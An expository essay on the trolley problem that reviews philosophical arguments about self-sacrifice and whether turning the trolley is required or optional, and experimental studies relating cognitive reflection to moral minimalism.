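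Thomson could answer that these examples are unlike hers, because you ought to have given up the toenail, whereas the bystander does nothing wrong by declining to die. This suggests a narrower principle, which Shaver considers on her behalf, that you may impose a loss on someone else if and only if you would have been required to bear it yourself. Shaver is less confident of this principle than of the verdict that the bystander may turn the trolley, so he thinks the case counts against the principle. He adds that the bystander needn't die, probably because people may give their own lives special weight. This explains why the bystander may refuse to sacrifice himself, but not why it would be wrong for him to sacrifice the workman.

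Shaver doubts that it is wrong for the bystander to turn the trolley onto the workman, even when a third track would let him turn it onto himself. Plausibly, the bystander's best option is to turn it onto himself, the next best is to turn it onto the workman, and the worst is to do nothing. If he is too scared to take the best option, it would be odd if he were morally required to take the worst. Killing the workman then may reflect badly on his character, but letting five people die reflects worse on it.

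Kamm questions whether a verdict about three options can settle a case with two. You may kill someone to stop him committing a murder if there is no other way, but not if you could stop him by shooting him in the leg. Thomson's case is a little different, because her bystander may decline to sacrifice himself, whereas you ought to shoot the murderer in the leg. But Kamm points out that an option can affect whether the others are permissible even if nobody takes it. Perhaps someone has to treat himself and another person alike only when he can choose between them. One could then agree that the bystander may not kill the workman when he could sacrifice himself instead, and still think that he may turn the trolley in the ordinary case.

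Kamm also distinguishes between asking a person to volunteer for a loss and imposing the loss on him. Suppose that five people are drowning and you need your life preserver to stay afloat. You may keep it. If you don't need it, you may give it to the five instead of to a sixth swimmer, although he doesn't agree and will drown. You have then imposed on him a loss that you could have refused for yourself. Thomson would reply that you only let the sixth swimmer die, whereas the bystander kills the workman. That is a fair reply, but it relies on the difference between killing and letting die, which isn't part of the principle about bearing the losses of one's own good deeds.

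Kamm also imagines a case that involves more than letting someone die, in which you put a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and kill someone else. She thinks you may do this even if you would not, and need not, put up a shield that would deflect the trolley onto you. This case is closer to the switch case, so it is less useful as independent evidence, since anyone who agrees with Thomson about the switch will probably say the same about the shield.

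According to Kamm, treating the workman as an equal requires the bystander to recognise that others may do the same to him. The philosopher William FitzPatrick proposed a similar principle in 2009, on which the bystander respects the workman as an equal if he accepts that the workman would have had the same right to sacrifice *him*, had their positions been reversed. Di Nucci, in *Trolleys and Double Effect in Experimental Ethics*, calls this "the Law of the Jungle", because it lets whoever happens to be at the switch kill the other person. He also finds it incoherent, because if I recognise your right to kill me, it seems that I shouldn't resist, yet the principle allows people to exploit their position.

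Neither complaint is decisive. The principle applies only when killing one person saves several, whereas the law of the jungle has no such limit. Also, someone can be permitted to do something without others having a duty to put up with it. Kamm holds that the bystander may turn the trolley and that the workman, if he had his own switch, would be permitted to send it back.

The part of Thomson's argument about the generous bystander has fewer defenders. Those who think that he may turn the trolley have always known that the workman doesn't agree to die, so pointing this out gives them no new reason to change their minds. Shaver adds that if the lack of consent were enough to forbid turning, Thomson wouldn't have needed the third track. Di Nucci concedes the point about consent but thinks that Thomson's argument really rests on the claim that dying for five strangers has no moral value. Thomson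 did write that she wouldn't be proud of her children if they valued their own lives so little. But the bystander's reason for turning the trolley is that five people will live, and that reason doesn't depend on whether the workman's death would be noble.

Kamm's objection about the driver counts against Foot's explanation as well as Thomson's. If someone may kill one person whenever he would otherwise kill five, then a driver who can stop his trolley only by pressing a button that topples a man off a footbridge may press it. Kamm thinks he may not. She also doubts that the driver must turn the trolley. If he says he can't deliberately kill someone to prevent deaths that are largely due to a brake failure, it isn't clear to her that he treats the five unjustly. Graham (2017), in *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, also finds Thomson's later view illuminating but mistaken. So far, the objections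 to Thomson's case against turning seem stronger than the case itself.

### Asking people about self-sacrifice

Thomson relied partly on her readers' agreement, hoping they would find it unacceptable for a bystander with three options to kill the workman. She asked "how dare he throw the switch to the right" if he could turn the trolley onto himself. Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser tested whether people agree with her in an experiment published in 2011. Di Nucci reproduces their question and results in *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*.

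Huebner and Hauser described an empty boxcar rolling towards five people. Jesse can divert it to the right, where it will kill one person, or to the left, where Jesse's own foot is stuck in the track. The question was "What should Jesse do?" In another version, "you" replaced Jesse's name. Di Nucci later gave the "you" version to his own volunteers. The table shows the answers. Di Nucci's percentages are calculated from his counts for the 74 people who answered this question first.

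| Person at the switch | Should kill the other person | Should sacrifice himself or herself | Should do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jesse (Huebner and Hauser) | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| "You" (Huebner and Hauser) | 48% | 34% | 18% |
| "You" (Di Nucci) | 35% | 15% | 50% |

Huebner and Hauser concluded that Thomson's intuition is "radically at odds" with common sense, since only about 18% of their participants would let the boxcar run on. But Thomson argues that the bystander may either do nothing or sacrifice himself, although she doesn't admire the second choice. Her view conflicts only with the answer that Jesse should kill the other person, which 43% of participants gave in one version and 48% in the other. Assuming people don't think one should do what is forbidden, at least that many disagree with her. The share may be higher, because someone could say that Jesse should sacrifice himself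 and still think he may kill the other person.

Di Nucci objected instead that the experimenters should also have asked about the ordinary case, since Thomson used the third track to change our minds about it. In December 2011, he recruited 152 people for an online survey with three versions. One group of 75 answered the question that included self-sacrifice as an option and then the ordinary question, in which the only options were "I do nothing" and "I flip the switch". A group of 45 answered the same two questions in the opposite order. A control group of 32 answered a question in which a stranger stood on each side track, and then the ordinary one.

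In the ordinary case, 67% of those who saw it first said they should flip the switch. 39% said so after considering self-sacrifice, and 56% after the question with two strangers. Di Nucci writes that a large majority of people who have considered self-sacrifice think it is not permissible to kill the one, which is "exactly what Thomson's argument had predicted".

However, he asked his participants what they *should* do, not what was permissible. Someone who thinks that flipping the switch is optional can still choose "I do nothing". So many, or even all, of the 61% who chose it after considering self-sacrifice could think that flipping is permissible. The result shows that fewer people favoured turning the trolley, but not how many thought turning it was forbidden.

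It is also unclear whether the option of self-sacrifice caused the drop. The control group's 56% lies between the other two figures and doesn't differ significantly from either. Di Nucci acknowledges in a footnote that this weakens his claim, but in the main text he attributes the drop to that option. The uneven group sizes are another worry. If each participant had been equally likely to get any version, group sizes as far apart as 75, 45 and 32 would come up less than once in ten thousand surveys. Perhaps the software favoured one version, or perhaps people abandoned some versions more often than others, in which case the people who finished each version may have differed from the start.

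The totals suggest a simpler explanation, that many participants may have repeated their earlier decision about whether to kill a stranger. In the group that began with self-sacrifice, 26 people chose to kill the other person in the first question, and 29 flipped the switch in the ordinary one. In the control group, 20 people diverted the boxcar onto one of the two strangers, and 18 then flipped the switch. Di Nucci doesn't report each person's pair of answers, so it's impossible to tell how many repeated their decision.

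When they faced the self-sacrifice question first, half of Di Nucci's participants said they should do nothing, compared with 18% of Huebner and Hauser's, who read the same words. The order of questions can't explain this difference, so the two experiments must have involved rather different people. That makes it risky to compare Di Nucci's 39% with the roughly 90% who find turning the trolley permissible on Hauser's Moral Sense Test website, as Di Nucci does in his later paper.

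Experiments like these can show how many people share Thomson's premise that a bystander may not impose on someone else a harm he could bear himself. That matters because she supports the premise mainly by expecting us to agree with it, but the experiments can't show whether it is true. Thomson rejected the majority's verdict on the ordinary case, so her argument hardly depends on whether 48% disagree with her about the third track or 61% of Di Nucci's group would do nothing. People who change their minds after thinking about self-sacrifice may have understood the workman's position for the first time, or they may just have become more squeamish. Di Nucci discusses both possibilities and concludes that, either way, people's intuitions about the switch are unstable. His data support this modest conclusion much better than they support any verdict on Thomson's premise. The difference between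 67% and 39% is statistically significant, and it fits the order effects that Lanteri and colleagues found among their Italian students.

Bahník, Efendic and Vranka (2020), in *Sacrificing Oneself or Another*, suspected that "should" had also distorted Huebner and Hauser's results, because people may consider their own interests when they ask themselves what they should do. Their first two experiments had 198 people from a German university's volunteer pool and 273 Americans. Each participant read four stories in which one death would save several people. In one story, the crew in the upper part of a damaged submarine are running out of air, and the participant can save them by releasing a hatch that will crush either the participant or another crew member, depending on the version. The question was either "Should you release the hatch?" or "Is it wrong to release the hatch?"

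When the question was "should", participants approved of sacrificing themselves and sacrificing another person about equally often. When it was "wrong", they approved less often of sacrificing another person, with odds about a third as high as for self-sacrifice in the German experiment and half as high in the American one. So people saw the moral difference Thomson relies on, but only when they had to say what was wrong. A larger experiment with 1,578 Czech university applicants found a small, non-significant difference in the same direction for "wrong". When asked whether they or someone else should *not* release the hatch, these applicants were more willing to sacrifice the other person.

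None of these stories offered the participant a choice between dying and killing someone else, so they don't test Thomson's premise directly. They do bear on the difference between required and permissible. In the first two experiments, people approved of the sacrifice less often when the question used "should" than when it used "wrong". We would expect this if some participants thought the sacrifice was optional, because they could answer no to both questions.

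### Why turning might be required

Frowe accepts that the bystander has a lesser-evil justification, meaning that he may infringe the workman's rights because doing so prevents a much greater harm. She defends her Requirement Thesis, which says that someone with such a justification for harming one person for the sake of others ordinarily has to act on it, because these are rescue cases. We have a duty to rescue people unless doing so would demand too much of us or violate someone else's rights. If neither exception applies, we must rescue them, even if that harms an innocent person.

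Gordon-Solmon and Pummer (2022), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications*, set out her argument as three premises.

- If someone can minimise harm to others at a reasonable cost to himself, and no one's rights are violated, he must do it.
- By turning the trolley, the bystander would minimise harm without violating anyone's rights.
- He would not bear an unreasonable cost.

It follows that he must turn the trolley.

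Frowe agrees with utilitarians that turning the trolley is required, but for different reasons. On her account, people don't have to make unreasonable sacrifices or violate rights to rescue others. Utilitarians recognise neither limit. So a participant who answers that turning the trolley is required may simply think that people have a strong duty to rescue.

Some philosophers object that turning the trolley does violate the workman's rights. In Frowe's argument, however, violating a right means contravening it *impermissibly*, so this objection implies that the bystander may not turn the trolley. Thomson could raise it in 2008, when she thought turning was impermissible, but nobody who thinks turning is optional can. Thomson's 1985 view, that the bystander permissibly infringes the workman's right, is compatible with Frowe's premise.

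Others object that if the bystander turns the trolley he makes himself a killer, and that this is too much to demand of anyone. This would explain why the driver might have a duty that the bystander lacks, since the driver will kill somebody whatever he does. But it gives the wrong reason for leaving the trolley alone. A bystander who can't bring himself to throw the switch is more likely to be thinking of what he would do to the workman than of what he would do to himself. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer agree with Frowe that turning the trolley would not demand too much of the bystander.

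Philosophers who think turning the trolley is merely permissible reject Frowe's claim that people must minimise harm whenever they can do so without violating rights or making an unreasonable sacrifice. Frowe allows that the reasons for preventing harm and the reasons against infringing rights may sometimes balance exactly, in which case the agent may do either. This exception to her claim is narrow, though. If the reasons balance exactly when turning the trolley saves five lives, the bystander must turn it when doing so also saves a sixth person's leg. Most non-consequentialists think that he may turn it or not, whether he would save five, six or seven people.

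So Gordon-Solmon and Pummer amend the premise to say that one must minimise harm when the moral reasons for doing so *outweigh* the moral reasons against, and the cost to oneself isn't unreasonable. They accept this version but deny that it gives Frowe her conclusion. To derive a duty to turn the trolley, she must also assume that reasons which don't outweigh each other balance exactly. They reply that she gives no argument for this assumption, and that there is another possibility.

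### Rough balance

Suppose you have job offers from two law firms that are alike except that one pays slightly more. The extra money settles the choice. Now suppose you are torn between a career in law, which pays better and is more secure, and a career in philosophy, which is more interesting and gives you more freedom. If the law firm raises its offer slightly, you will probably still be torn. Philosophers call this insensitivity to sweetening, and Gordon-Solmon and Pummer treat it as the hallmark of reasons that balance only roughly. Neither side outweighs the other, but they aren't exactly equal either, because then any small improvement would decide the choice.

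Philosophers disagree about how to explain rough balance. Some say the two sides are incommensurable, meaning no common scale measures both. Others say it is indeterminate which side is stronger, or that the sides are "on a par", a relation Ruth Chang distinguishes from being better, worse or equal. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer don't need to choose between these explanations.

They think the bystander's choice resembles the choice between law and philosophy. The reasons for turning the trolley come from the lives of the five, and the reason against comes from the workman's right not to be killed. It would be a remarkable coincidence if that right had exactly the same weight as some whole number of lives. If the reasons balance only roughly, saving a sixth person may strengthen the case for turning without making it decisive. But if the switch had one setting that saved five people and another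 that saved six, and either would kill the workman, a bystander who turned the trolley would have to choose the setting that saved six, though he could still leave the trolley alone.

Gordon-Solmon and Pummer claim only that their proposal is at least as plausible as Frowe's, which doesn't refute her conclusion but does mean she needs a further argument. If she could show that reasons to save lives and reasons to respect rights always have precise weights, rough balance would be impossible and almost no cases would be optional. But the claim that they do is much harder to believe than the claim that the bystander may leave the trolley alone.

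Graham (2023), in *Must we turn the trolley?*, a chapter in the collection Lillehammer edited, also defends the view that turning the trolley is optional. Graham argues that Frowe's premise about preventing harm is false, and adds an independent argument, originally Kamm's, that the bystander may leave the trolley alone.

### How many lives would make it required?

Gordon-Solmon and Pummer expect the optional range to end somewhere. Saving one life is not enough to justify killing the workman, and saving a hundred would probably be enough to require it. They suggest that if saving at least N lives makes it permissible to infringe a right, then saving more than M × N lives makes it required, where M is some number greater than 1. The more stringent the right, the larger N is.

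Suppose that M is 5. In the switch case, N might be 3. Since 5 × 3 = 15, turning the trolley is then optional when it saves 3 to 15 people and required when it saves more. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer think that killing someone as a means infringes a more stringent right than killing them as a side effect, so N might be 100 for pushing a man in front of the trolley. Pushing him is then optional when it saves 100 to 500 people and required when it saves more.

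| Number of people saved by killing one | Turning the trolley (N = 3) | Pushing the man (N = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | forbidden | forbidden |
| 5 | optional | forbidden |
| 15 | optional | forbidden |
| 16 | required | forbidden |
| 100 | required | optional |
| 500 | required | optional |
| 501 | required | required |

With five people on the track, the formula makes turning optional and pushing forbidden, the verdicts most non-consequentialists accept. It also makes the optional range wider for pushing than for turning, because multiplying a larger N by the same M leaves a larger gap.

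The same formula can describe the rival views. For a utilitarian, both N and M are 1, whether the act is turning or pushing. Killing one person to save another is permissible because the totals are equal, and killing one to save more than one is required. For Frowe, M is close to 1 and N is larger than 1, so turning becomes required almost as soon as it becomes permissible. Frowe and those who think turning is optional disagree mostly about the size of M.

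Gordon-Solmon and Pummer offer the numbers only as illustrations, and the idea of rough balance does not imply that M should be the same for every right. The sharp boundaries are also artificial. Taken literally, the formula implies that a sixteenth life turns an optional act into a required one, although a sixth does not. A defender could reasonably say that the boundaries are vague, like the boundary between a few people and a crowd.

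A more serious limitation is that rough balance doesn't capture what many people seem to believe, which is that the bystander would do better to turn the trolley but needn't do it. This belief would help to explain why Gold and colleagues' participants said "should" so much more often than Sheskin and Baumard's said "required". If the reasons for and against turning are roughly balanced, turning isn't the better choice. If turning is better because the moral reasons for it are stronger, the amended premise makes it required, unless it would place an unreasonable burden on the bystander.

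In *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options*, Gordon-Solmon (2023) offers two further accounts that may leave room for this view. The Prerogative Account appeals to permissions to do less than the best, which usually exist because people may give their own concerns extra weight. The Permissible Moral Mistakes Account allows that someone can make a moral mistake without acting impermissibly, as a bystander who leaves the trolley alone might. Gordon-Solmon regards both as compatible with the Parity Account, the rough-balance idea, so different accounts might explain different people's judgments.

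If ordinary people think along the lines of the formula, each with their own N and M, the share who call turning the trolley required should rise with the number of people it would save. Far more of Sheskin and Baumard's participants accepted killing one workman to save five than to save one, as we would expect if many people's N lies between 2 and 5. But when they asked whether it was *required* to kill one person to save several, the number saved was always five, so their results don't show how that answer changes as the number grows.

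An experimenter could ask whether turning the trolley is acceptable and whether it is required when it is heading for 5, 20, 100 or 500 people. If Frowe's view matches ordinary judgment, the shares answering "acceptable" and "required" should be close at every number. If the rough balance view matches it, the share answering "required" should be well below the share answering "acceptable" until the numbers are large. Estimating any one person's M would require asking that person both questions.

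## Asking each person both questions

Royzman, Landy and Leeman (2015), in *Are thoughtful people more utilitarian?*, asked each participant whether a sacrifice was permissible and whether it was required. The answers fell into three patterns, which were strict utilitarian (yes to both), moral minimalist (permissible but not required) and strict deontological (no to both). Sheskin and Baumard had to estimate the number of minimalists by subtracting one group's yes answers from another's. Because Royzman and colleagues had both answers from each person, they could identify individual minimalists and look for what they had in common.

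### Reflection and the Cognitive Reflection Test

Royzman and colleagues wanted to know whether reflective people judge these cases differently. Greene's dual-process model of moral judgment attributes deontological judgments to quick emotional reactions and utilitarian judgments to slow, controlled reasoning. If the model is right, people who tend to stop and check their first thoughts should give more utilitarian answers.

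The usual measure of this tendency is the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Shane Frederick published in 2005. It has three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the participant is asked for the ball's price. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is five cents. The score is the number of correct answers.

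Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) found that people with higher CRT scores gave more utilitarian answers to dilemmas. But Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, point out that most such studies asked only whether the sacrifice was acceptable or wrong, so researchers counted minimalists as utilitarians.

When Royzman and colleagues separated the two groups, participants with higher CRT scores were more likely to be minimalists in both studies (r = .17 and .29), but not more likely to show the strict utilitarian pattern (r = −.03 and −.13). CRT scores also had almost no relation to participants' willingness to perform the sacrifice themselves (r = .04). The link to minimalism was modest, with CRT scores predicting about 3% of the variation in one study and 8% in the other, but it remained after controlling for age, sex, mood, education and the wish to make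 a good impression.

Minimalists alone could produce the earlier finding. Suppose, for example, that 100 people with low CRT scores and 100 with high scores judge the same sacrifice.

| View of the sacrifice | Low scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|
| required | 20 | 20 |
| merely permissible | 40 | 55 |
| forbidden | 40 | 25 |
| **Yes to "Is it permissible?"** | 60 | 75 |
| **Yes to "Is it required?"** | 20 | 20 |

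Equal numbers of high and low scorers think the sacrifice is required, but 15 more high scorers than low scorers think it is permissible. An experimenter who asks only whether it is permissible will see the difference between the groups and may conclude that reflection makes people utilitarian.

Gouiran and Cova describe similar results from Piazza and Sousa (2014), who asked participants whether each of several kinds of act, such as lying and torture, was never permissible, permissible when it would do more good than harm, or obligatory when it would. People who gave the tempting wrong answers on the CRT chose "never" more often (r = .20) and "permissible" less often (r = −.21). CRT scores were unrelated to how often people chose "obligatory" (r = −.005).

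These results remove much of the support that the CRT seemed to give to the idea of the reflective utilitarian. They don't prove that reflection has no effect on the judgment that a sacrifice is required, because if very few people make that judgment, it hardly varies, and researchers will struggle to find any trait that predicts it. None of Lanteri's 62 students, for instance, thought that both pulling the lever and pushing the man were obligatory. Still, neither of Royzman and colleagues' two correlations for the strict utilitarian pattern was positive.

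More worryingly, the minimalist pattern may partly measure careful reading. A hurried participant may treat "Is it permissible?" and "Is it required?" as the same question and answer yes to both or no to both, which puts them in one of the strict patterns whatever they believe. Since careful readers probably also do better on the CRT, high scorers would look more minimalist even if their moral views were the same as everyone else's. Experimenters could check this by giving each person only one of the questions, as Sheskin and Baumard did, along with the CRT. If higher scorers still said "permissible" more often and "required" no more often, careless reading of two similar questions could not explain the result.

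It is also unclear what the CRT measures. Baron, Scott and colleagues (2015), in *Why does the Cognitive Reflection Test (sometimes) predict utilitarian moral judgment*, found that similar problems with no obvious tempting answer can predict utilitarian judgment just as well, so the ability to resist a first impression may not explain the link. They suggest actively open-minded thinking instead, which is roughly a willingness to look for reasons against one's own beliefs.

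Defenders of the dual-process model also have evidence. Across eight studies, Patil et al. (2021) found that better reasoning ability and a more deliberative style were associated with a preference for utilitarian solutions but not with concern about harm. They used process dissociation, which estimates a person's concern for outcomes separately from their aversion to causing harm. This is good evidence that reflective people give weight to outcomes. But minimalists may also prefer the outcome with fewer deaths while thinking that nobody is required to kill someone to bring it about.

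### The moral myopia model

Landy and Royzman (2018), in *The Moral Myopia Model*, explain the link between reflection and minimalism by how many considerations a person takes into account. People who deliberate attend to several concerns rather than a single salient one. In the switch case, someone who thinks only of the five will conclude that the bystander must turn the trolley, while someone who thinks only of the workman's right not to be killed will conclude that the bystander must not. Someone who keeps both in mind will be reluctant to condemn either choice.

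The name comes from research on alcohol, which suggests that drunk people respond mainly to the most obvious cues around them. Landy and Royzman also cite experiments in which Mann and Ward distracted some dieters with a mental task. Distracted dieters ate more than undistracted ones in a room where food was the only thing that stood out, but less in a room with a scale and diet books. The undistracted dieters ate a moderate amount in both rooms, apparently because they could keep both their appetite and their diet in mind. Landy and Royzman also cite a study by Cokely and Kelley, in which better thinkers were more likely to choose a gamble with a higher expected value over a certain gain. The number of considerations they thought about fully accounted for this.

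Landy and Royzman use the same idea to explain how people tell immoral acts from merely unconventional ones. Someone who notices only that an act breaks a rule may treat it as immoral, whereas someone who deliberates may also ask whether it harms anyone. They draw on *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* (Royzman, Landy and Goodwin, 2014), which found that people with higher CRT scores were more selective about which violations they treated as wrong regardless of social norms.

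But noticing several considerations doesn't by itself make an act optional. Frowe takes the workman's rights into account and still concludes that the bystander must turn the trolley, while Thomson took the five lives into account and came to think that the bystander must not. Landy and Royzman's explanation therefore needs a further claim, that people who see both sides usually find that neither outweighs the other. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer's idea of rough balance would supply it.

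The model also predicts that reflective people will avoid both strict patterns. Royzman and colleagues found no significant link between CRT scores and either strict pattern, but this is weak evidence against the model. If every answer falls into one of three patterns and high scorers give more minimalist answers, they must give fewer answers that fit at least one of the strict patterns. The decrease may have been split between the two, making each change too small to detect.

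A direct test would copy the experiments on dieters. Experimenters could distract some participants while they read a story that dwells on the five, and others while they read one that dwells on the workman. On the myopia model, distraction should increase "required" answers to the first story and "forbidden" answers to the second. If distraction instead made people more deontological in both stories, that would support Greene's model.

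The evidence on what reflection makes people notice is mixed. Ng, Luke and Gawronski, whose work Kara-Yakoubian (2025) describes in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, found that thinking about the reasons for one's choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences. In *Hunger Bias or Gut Instinct?*, an experimental paper on hunger and moral judgment, higher CRT scores went with a stronger aversion to causing harm (r = .235) and had no clear relation to maximising good outcomes (r = .048). Neither result fits the idea that reflection makes people utilitarian. Nor do they fit the myopia model neatly, since people who take more into account should be more sensitive to both consequences and norms. Gouiran and Cova suggest instead that reflective people are more lenient about wrongdoing.

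### Three studies in Turkey

Aktas, Yilmaz and Bahçekapili (2017), in *Moral pluralism on the trolley tracks*, tested whether Royzman and colleagues' findings held for people in Turkey, most of them Muslim. In their first study, 269 university students read four dilemmas. Two were versions of the switch and footbridge cases, and in the other two a surgeon could save five patients with the organs of an accident victim, either by cutting the victim's artery or by letting a nurse give him a lethal drug by mistake. A research assistant approached 246 people on the streets of Istanbul for the second study, and the third used 389 students. These two studies kept only the switch case and the nurse case.

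Participants judged whether each sacrifice was right or wrong, then rated how permissible and how required it was on scales from 1 to 7. Aktas and colleagues added the two ratings to get a "utilitarianism" score and subtracted the required rating from the permissible one to get a "minimalism" score, then totalled each score over the dilemmas. Participants also took the CRT and responded to nine statements, such as "Payback needs to be quick and nasty," from a personality questionnaire that measures psychopathic tendencies in the general population.

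| Study | CRT and minimalism | CRT and utilitarianism | Psychopathy and utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 269 students | .135 | −.067 | .151 |
| 2: 246 people in Istanbul | .233 | .004 | .185 |
| 3: 389 students | .068 | −.052 | .235 |

The last two figures, for the third study, come from Aktas and colleagues' table, but their text gives −.084 and .186. With either pair of figures, reflective people did not score higher on utilitarianism in any of the three studies, but people with more psychopathic tendencies did in all of them.

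The link between the CRT and minimalism is less secure. It was clearly significant in the second study (p = .001), narrowly missed significance in the first (p = .061) and was absent or very weak in the third (p = .210). Missing data may explain some of this variation. With all 269 students in the first study, a correlation of .135 would have a p-value of about .03, so the reported .061 implies that only about 190 of them had usable scores on both measures. The differences could also be due to chance. The average of the three correlations, with larger samples weighted more, is about .13, a little below the smaller of Royzman and colleagues' two figures. This average is reliably above zero, so a weak link probably exists, though only one of the three studies showed it clearly.

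Religiosity accounts for at most a small part of the link between CRT scores and minimalism. Participants who called themselves more religious had lower minimalism scores in every study (r = −.153, −.129 and −.222) and did slightly worse on the CRT, and Royzman and colleagues did not control for religion. But holding religiosity constant in the Turkish data only lowers the correlations between the CRT and minimalism to about .11, .22 and .05.

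In the first study, Aktas and colleagues also asked the students to choose one of five reasons for each judgment. Of the 105 who thought it right to divert the trolley, 43 chose the statement that moral action ensures the well-being of the greatest number, and 37 said that moral reasons had not played an important role. Of the 153 who thought it wrong, 61 chose a rule against intentionally harming the innocent, and 42 chose the statement that interfering with the natural course of events is wrong. Someone who leaves the trolley alone out of respect for fate may give the same pair of answers as a strict deontologist, but for a different reason.

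### Adding and subtracting the ratings

Royzman and colleagues put people into categories, whereas Aktas and colleagues calculated scores, which measure something slightly different. Here is how five invented respondents would score on a single dilemma.

| Respondent's view | Permissible | Required | Utilitarianism (sum) | Minimalism (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one must do it | 7 | 7 | 14 | 0 |
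| one may do it but needn't | 7 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| no firm view | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| probably wrong | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| one must not do it | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A convinced minimalist and a person with no firm view both get a utilitarianism score of 8, although neither thinks that the sacrifice is required. People who think one must make the sacrifice get the same minimalism score as people who think one must not.

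The difference is a reasonable measure of minimalism. It does for each person what subtracting 36% from 70% did for Sheskin and Baumard's groups. The sum is a poor measure of utilitarianism. Suppose we count both ratings from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, and call them *p* for permissible and *r* for required. A consistent person's *r* is never higher than their *p*, so we can divide the scale into three parts:

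- strict utilitarianism = *r*
- minimalism = *p* − *r*
- rejection of the sacrifice = 6 − *p*

These always add up to 6. Aktas and colleagues used the sum *p* + *r*, which equals 2*r* + (*p* − *r*). So it counts strict utilitarianism twice and adds minimalism, the view it is supposed to exclude. The required rating alone would have been a better measure.

In the second study, people with higher CRT scores had higher differences, but their sums were neither higher nor lower. The sum and the difference come from the same two ratings, so if these people had only rated the sacrifices as more permissible, their sums would have been higher too. They must have rated the sacrifices as more permissible and *less* required, by about the same amount. We would expect this result if reflective people moved towards minimalism from both strict patterns, as the myopia model predicts.

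Psychopathy showed the opposite pattern in the first two studies. It correlated with the sum of the two ratings but not with their difference, so people with more psychopathic tendencies gave higher ratings on both scales. They may have thought the sacrifices were required, or they may just have disapproved less, giving 3 and 3 where others gave 1 and 1. The second possibility is serious because most of these participants rejected the sacrifices. In the first study, 93% thought it wrong to ignore the nurse's mistake, and that case supplies half of the score in the later studies. The correlations with psychopathy may therefore reflect how strongly people condemn killing more than who thinks it is required.

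Aktas and colleagues say that Royzman and colleagues found a similar link between utilitarianism and psychopathy. In their abstract, however, Royzman and colleagues report that people with less empathic concern were more *willing to perform* the sacrifice, which doesn't mean they thought that everyone must perform it.

In the third study, Aktas and colleagues tried to measure "real-life utilitarianism" by asking whether well-off people are morally required to give to charity for children in poor countries, and whether we are morally required to give up luxuries to slow global warming. People who agreed more tended to have higher utilitarianism scores on the dilemmas (r = .172) and lower minimalism scores (r = −.146), but agreement was unrelated to psychopathy. Aktas and colleagues conclude that some people choose the sacrifice out of concern for the greater good and others out of indifference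 to the victim.

A simpler explanation is that some people use the phrase "morally required" freely. They will tend to agree with both statements, which contain that phrase, and to give the sacrifices high required ratings, which raises the sum and lowers the difference. They could do this without being utilitarian. Participants who agreed with the two statements also agreed more with the deontological, virtue-based and fatalistic reasons for their judgments, which we wouldn't expect of people whose distinctive concern was maximising welfare.

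### A single scale from forbidden to obligatory

Researchers can also combine both questions in a single scale. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) had visitors to the Moral Sense Test website rate a character's harmful act or omission on a seven-point scale, with "permissible" at 4, halfway between "forbidden" and "obligatory". Arutyunova and colleagues later used the same scale in Russia.

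On this scale, participants cannot contradict themselves by calling an act required but not permissible. Minimalism also has its own point, at 4, so researchers don't have to work it out by subtraction. Participants will probably read "permissible" as "merely permissible", since "obligatory" is a separate label.

However, 4 is also the natural answer for someone who isn't sure, so the scale can't separate minimalists from the undecided any better than Aktas and colleagues' sum does. Averaging the answers is a bigger problem. If ten people all think that turning the trolley is optional, their average is 4. If five think it is forbidden and five think it is obligatory, the average is also 4, although none of them is a minimalist.

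The same problem affects comparisons between cases. To test whether people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, Cushman and colleagues analysed answers from 332 visitors who each rated both versions of a story. In the "Switch" pair, the average rating was 0.26 points lower for the act than for the omission. About 9% of participants could have produced that gap by rating the omission permissible and the act forbidden, or by rating the omission obligatory and the act merely permissible, if everyone else rated the two alike. The first pattern would mean that more people think the act is wrong, and the second that fewer people think it is required. Cushman and colleagues describe such gaps as differences in how "permissible" people find the two versions, which fits only the first pattern. The average was good enough for their purpose, but to show how many people think an act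 is required, they would have had to report how many chose each number.

The unlabelled points between 4 and 7 might be more useful. Someone who thinks that turning the trolley is better but not required could choose 5 or 6, and yes or no answers to "permissible" and "required" can't record that view. But someone who thinks, without being certain, that the bystander must turn it could choose the same numbers, so researchers would need to label those points or also ask which choice is better.

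## Asking whether a sacrifice is appropriate, permissible, best or a duty

Gouiran and Cova asked separate questions instead of using a single scale from "forbidden" to "obligatory". In the last of their three studies, participants judged whether each sacrifice was appropriate, whether it was the best option and whether it was a moral duty. Nearly half also judged whether it was permissible.

Gouiran and Cova wanted to explain why, in Royzman and colleagues' results, reflective people seem readier than others to allow a sacrifice but no readier to recommend or require it. Greene's dual-process model would predict that reflective people favour the sacrifice more than others do on every question.

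The puzzle may not arise in every dilemma. Spears, Okan and colleagues, in *Can induced reflection affect moral decision-making?*, asked 452 people in Spain whether they thought they *should* carry out sacrifices such as asphyxiating their own child to save a group in hiding. Among participants who got no feedback on their test answers, those with higher CRT scores were more likely to say yes, although "should" asks for a recommendation. But in all three dilemmas the victim and the participant would both die without the sacrifice, and it is easier to recommend killing someone when this leaves nobody worse off.

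### Nuance or leniency

Landy and Royzman's explanation is that reflective people notice more considerations on each side. Gouiran and Cova call this the moral nuance account. They accept that it is partly right, but point out that people who see more considerations should then be less condemning of an act that most people condemn, and have more doubts about an act that most people allow.

The evidence Gouiran and Cova review doesn't show the second effect. Most people think it isn't wrong to keep your fortune when you could give it to strangers in need. A person who keeps the strangers in mind should be less sure of that, yet in earlier experiments by Jaquet and Cova, people with higher CRT scores were less likely to condemn those who kept their money. In other research, reflective people also judged accidental harm less harshly. Gouiran and Cova therefore propose that reflective people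 are more lenient in general.

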